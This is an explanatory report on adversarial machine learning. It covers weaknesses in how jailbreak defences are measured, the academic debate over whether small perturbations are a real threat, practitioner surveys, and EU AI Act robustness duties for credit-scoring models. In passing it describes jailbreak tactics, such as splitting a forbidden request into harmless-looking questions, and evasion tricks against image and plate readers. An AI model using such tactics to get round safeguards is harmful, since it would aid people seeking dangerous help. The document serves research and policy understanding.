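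Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defence can miss the same harmful answers that the judge misses. Suppose 100 attacks produce 40 harmful answers and the judge flags 30 of them. If the defence uses a similar filter and blocks the same 30, the measured attack success rate falls to zero, but 10 harmful answers still get through. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

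### Objections to the pessimistic view

Some researchers reply that progress looks slow only because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues agree that an attack is worth demonstrating if it could do clear and immediate harm, even if nobody can define the harm exactly. But for scientific understanding they want small, well-defined problems, because researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

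Another objection is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks. The label "guacamole" is right for a photo of guacamole and wrong for a photo of a cat, whereas a language model should never explain how to build explosives. Rando and colleagues answer that a model can express the same knowledge in many forms, and that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions.

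Companies also surround their models with filters and keep the details secret, which reduces harm in practice, and newer models are generally harder to attack. Rando and colleagues largely accept this, but they think the improvement is mostly in average cases. Determined attackers still get harmful answers from most models, and secrecy prevents outsiders from testing a system thoroughly.

The worst case matters more when a failure can do more harm. A spam filter that stops 98% of spam is useful even if a clever sender can always get through, but a single successful attack may be unacceptable for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

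### Attackers who ignore the rules

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that small perturbations are a security problem in the first place. In 2018 they looked for a real product that an attacker could defeat only with a change nobody would notice, and found none. They also examined the scenarios that researchers used to justify limits on the size of a change, and in each case the attacker had an easier option:

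- A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. The cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.
- A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines can coat the number plate with a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs. Unlike a subtle change to the plate, this could also defeat a person who reviews the pictures.
- A fraudster could alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who checks the image would notice. An ordinary forgery may work better.

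Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered inputs make this attack easier. For five random CIFAR-10 images, the chance of at least one error is about 49% with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and 22% with an ordinary one.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, then the best defence against small changes. They altered the background as much as they liked but left the digit unchanged, so people could still read it. The network failed every time. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the image at random, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

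Ian Goodfellow, a member of the team and co-inventor of the one-step attack on images, disagreed with his colleagues in the same paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The one-step attack leads straight to an error in most undefended models, although the errors it finds make up a vanishingly small part of all possible images. On his view, the choice of model should depend on how often attackers are present. If attackers alter a share a of the inputs, and the ordinary network gets all of those wrong, Mądry and colleagues' accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 favour the defended network when

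87.3(1 − a) + 45.8a > 95.2(1 − a),

which means when a exceeds about 15%. For a different defence, the paper gives a break-even point of 7.1%. Both figures treat all errors as equally costly and assume that attackers keep to the perturbation budget.

Companies also face more familiar threats. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a security analyst said that "our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", and called attacks on models futuristic. Spearphishing means sending deceptive messages to chosen people, often to steal their passwords. A thief who has a customer's password and phone may look like the customer to a fraud model, and so has no need to alter the input. In the 2022 field study, even the phishers who seemed to be evading a model mostly used tricks such as blurred logos. This is a strong argument for dealing with the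 familiar threats first, although neither the interviews nor the field study compared how much money each kind of attack loses companies.

### What would count as evidence

Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to name a real system and show that an attacker would gain by following the rules the researchers assume. They praise a spam study whose researchers first identified a trick that spammers really used, misspelling typical spam words, and then built a filter to resist it. If a defence makes more errors on ordinary inputs, they also want its designers to explain why users should accept those errors.

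Rando and colleagues would be more impressed by a defence that solves a precisely stated problem and survives adaptive attacks by people with full access to it than by one that only lowers attackers' average success rate.

The two groups agree on more than this suggests. Rando and colleagues cite Gilmer and colleagues' paper and, like Carlini and colleagues, treat resistance to small changes as necessary for security but not sufficient. They disagree mainly about whether work on the toy problem helps with real ones. Gilmer and colleagues think it has not, because the best defences are essentially trained on the kind of change used to test them and fail against other kinds, as the digit network did. Monotone malware detectors also weaken the case for solving the toy problem first. Their designers made them provably resistant to added content, the method that defeated CylancePROTECT, without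 first securing an image classifier.

### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build or protect machine-learning systems are another way to judge how serious the problem is. Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) used an anonymous questionnaire completed by 139 practitioners. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026) is based on 12 professionals and 15 students.

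| Study | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | Which attack would affect you most? | Poisoning 10, model theft 6, adversarial examples 2 |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | Have you experienced a circumvention of an AI system? | Yes 24, of whom 3 described evasion |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 8 professionals who knew neural networks | Which description best fits an attack on such a network? | Poisoning 5, altered inputs 2, reverse engineering 1 |

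In the 2020 interviews, only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject, and only 6 were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from Twitter users. The answers in the full list add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack, so at least one figure is slightly wrong. The sample included ten cybersecurity organisations and no start-ups, and most of the organisations operated in the United States or Europe.

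The three reports of evasion in the 2022 survey were weak. One respondent described job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two mentioned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Most of the other 21 replies were too vague to classify or described data breaches and conventional attacks, such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

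Three may still be an undercount. When asked later about privacy attacks, one respondent described users who tested different comments to see which ones triggered the company's spam and abuse models, then shared what they learned. This black-box evasion attack closely resembles the one Lowd and Meek studied in 2005, but it is not among the three.

Grosse and colleagues also asked why people considered evasion relevant or irrelevant to their work. Those who dismissed it mostly said that no attacker could reach the model's inputs (11 replies), that it did not apply to their use of the model (10), or that nobody would have a motive (7). Some who took it seriously saw it as a quality problem, such as overfitting, rather than a security problem. People who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them, so the ratings partly measure knowledge. To check the answers, the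 researchers included an invented attack that deletes a model before training. Respondents rated it lower than the real attacks, but some still expressed high concern.

Kakkad and colleagues surveyed professionals about their experience, but had students, all at Carnegie Mellon University, solve two puzzles about training a chatbot and give their opinion of puzzles as a way to learn. The study therefore does not compare what industry and academia think of the same attacks, despite its title. Professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. This contrast is weak evidence because it rests on twelve people, and the result for work experience in machine learning narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). The researchers recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference, so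 the answers may be older than the publication date suggests.

These samples are not random and cannot show how common evasion is. Participants volunteered, often through the researchers' own contacts or online groups, and could report only the attacks they had noticed. A successful adversarial example often looks like an ordinary error, so a company without the tools to detect such attacks will report few of them, however many occur.

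### Missing incident records

Public incident databases have the same weakness, because they include only cases that somebody has published. The phishing field study found almost nothing on evasion in the AI Incident Database, but then found dozens of possible cases in one company's logs.

Researchers who find a flaw in conventional software register it in a shared database, where it gets a unique number and a severity score out of 10. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed the same for machine learning, along with a common catalogue of attack methods. The scheme suits a fault that the vendor can patch in a particular product, such as the one in CylancePROTECT, but it works less well for adversarial examples in general, because almost every model has them and retraining may remove some while creating others.

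### What official texts require

The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, gives organisations a common vocabulary for describing their risks. It divides attacks on predictive models, such as classifiers, into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and treats generative models separately. It is voluntary guidance and sets no level of robustness that a model must reach.

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Where appropriate, the technical measures must also address poisoned training data, attacks on confidentiality and adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake").

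Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors and faults, and puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so what researchers measure as robust accuracy is cybersecurity in the Act's terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) examines such differences between legal and technical language and finds shortcomings in the provisions. Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or minimum score. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks, whose development the European Commission is to encourage.

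The duty was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days before. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Annex III covers assessing people's creditworthiness, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms, but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The fictional bank would therefore have to comply for a model that scores loan applicants, but not for the one that screens card payments.

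A system already in use before the relevant date is subject to the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore introduce a scoring model in November 2027 and keep it outside Article 15 as long as it did not significantly change the model's design.

The postponement gives standards bodies time to finish the overdue technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the law. But the new dates are fixed, as Legal 500 points out, so the duty will begin even if the standards are not ready.

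### What a lender would have to document

The Act requires the company that develops a credit-scoring model, called the provider, to state the model's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, also lists documented error rates and limits, and reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. Annex IV of the Act requires dated and signed test reports and a description of the cybersecurity measures. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form of this documentation. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that companies with fewer than 750 employees can now use it too, if they stay within certain financial limits.

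The table shows what the file for a fictional loan model might contain. The right-hand column is an illustration, since the law does not prescribe these tests.

| Subject | What the provider might record |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of defaults the model catches and share of good applicants it rejects, at the threshold in use |
| Errors and faults | Results when fields are missing or credit records are out of date, and who decides if the model fails |
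| Adversarial examples | Which fields applicants can edit, what each change costs them, which attacks the testers tried, and how many defaulters they got approved |
| Poisoning | Who can alter the repayment records used for training, and how the provider checks them |
| Use after release | Default rates among approved applicants, especially those whose stated income nobody verified |

The last row covers a separate duty to monitor the system once it is on the market. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Commission must publish guidance on this duty, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules begin to apply to lenders.

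Few developers are used to recording attacks in this way. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed the most common formats for describing models and datasets, found that they leave out security, and proposed adding a section for it. Developers might not fill it in, however. In a 2022 study that Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a model card (a short standard description), and fewer than 20% of the cards had a completed section on risks and limitations.

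What the file shows could also depend on the choice of test. In FraudBench, the same loan model looked safe when the testers discarded invalid records and vulnerable when they repaired them. Article 15 does not specify a method, so unless the standards or the Commission's guidelines do, a lender could choose the one that makes its model look safer.
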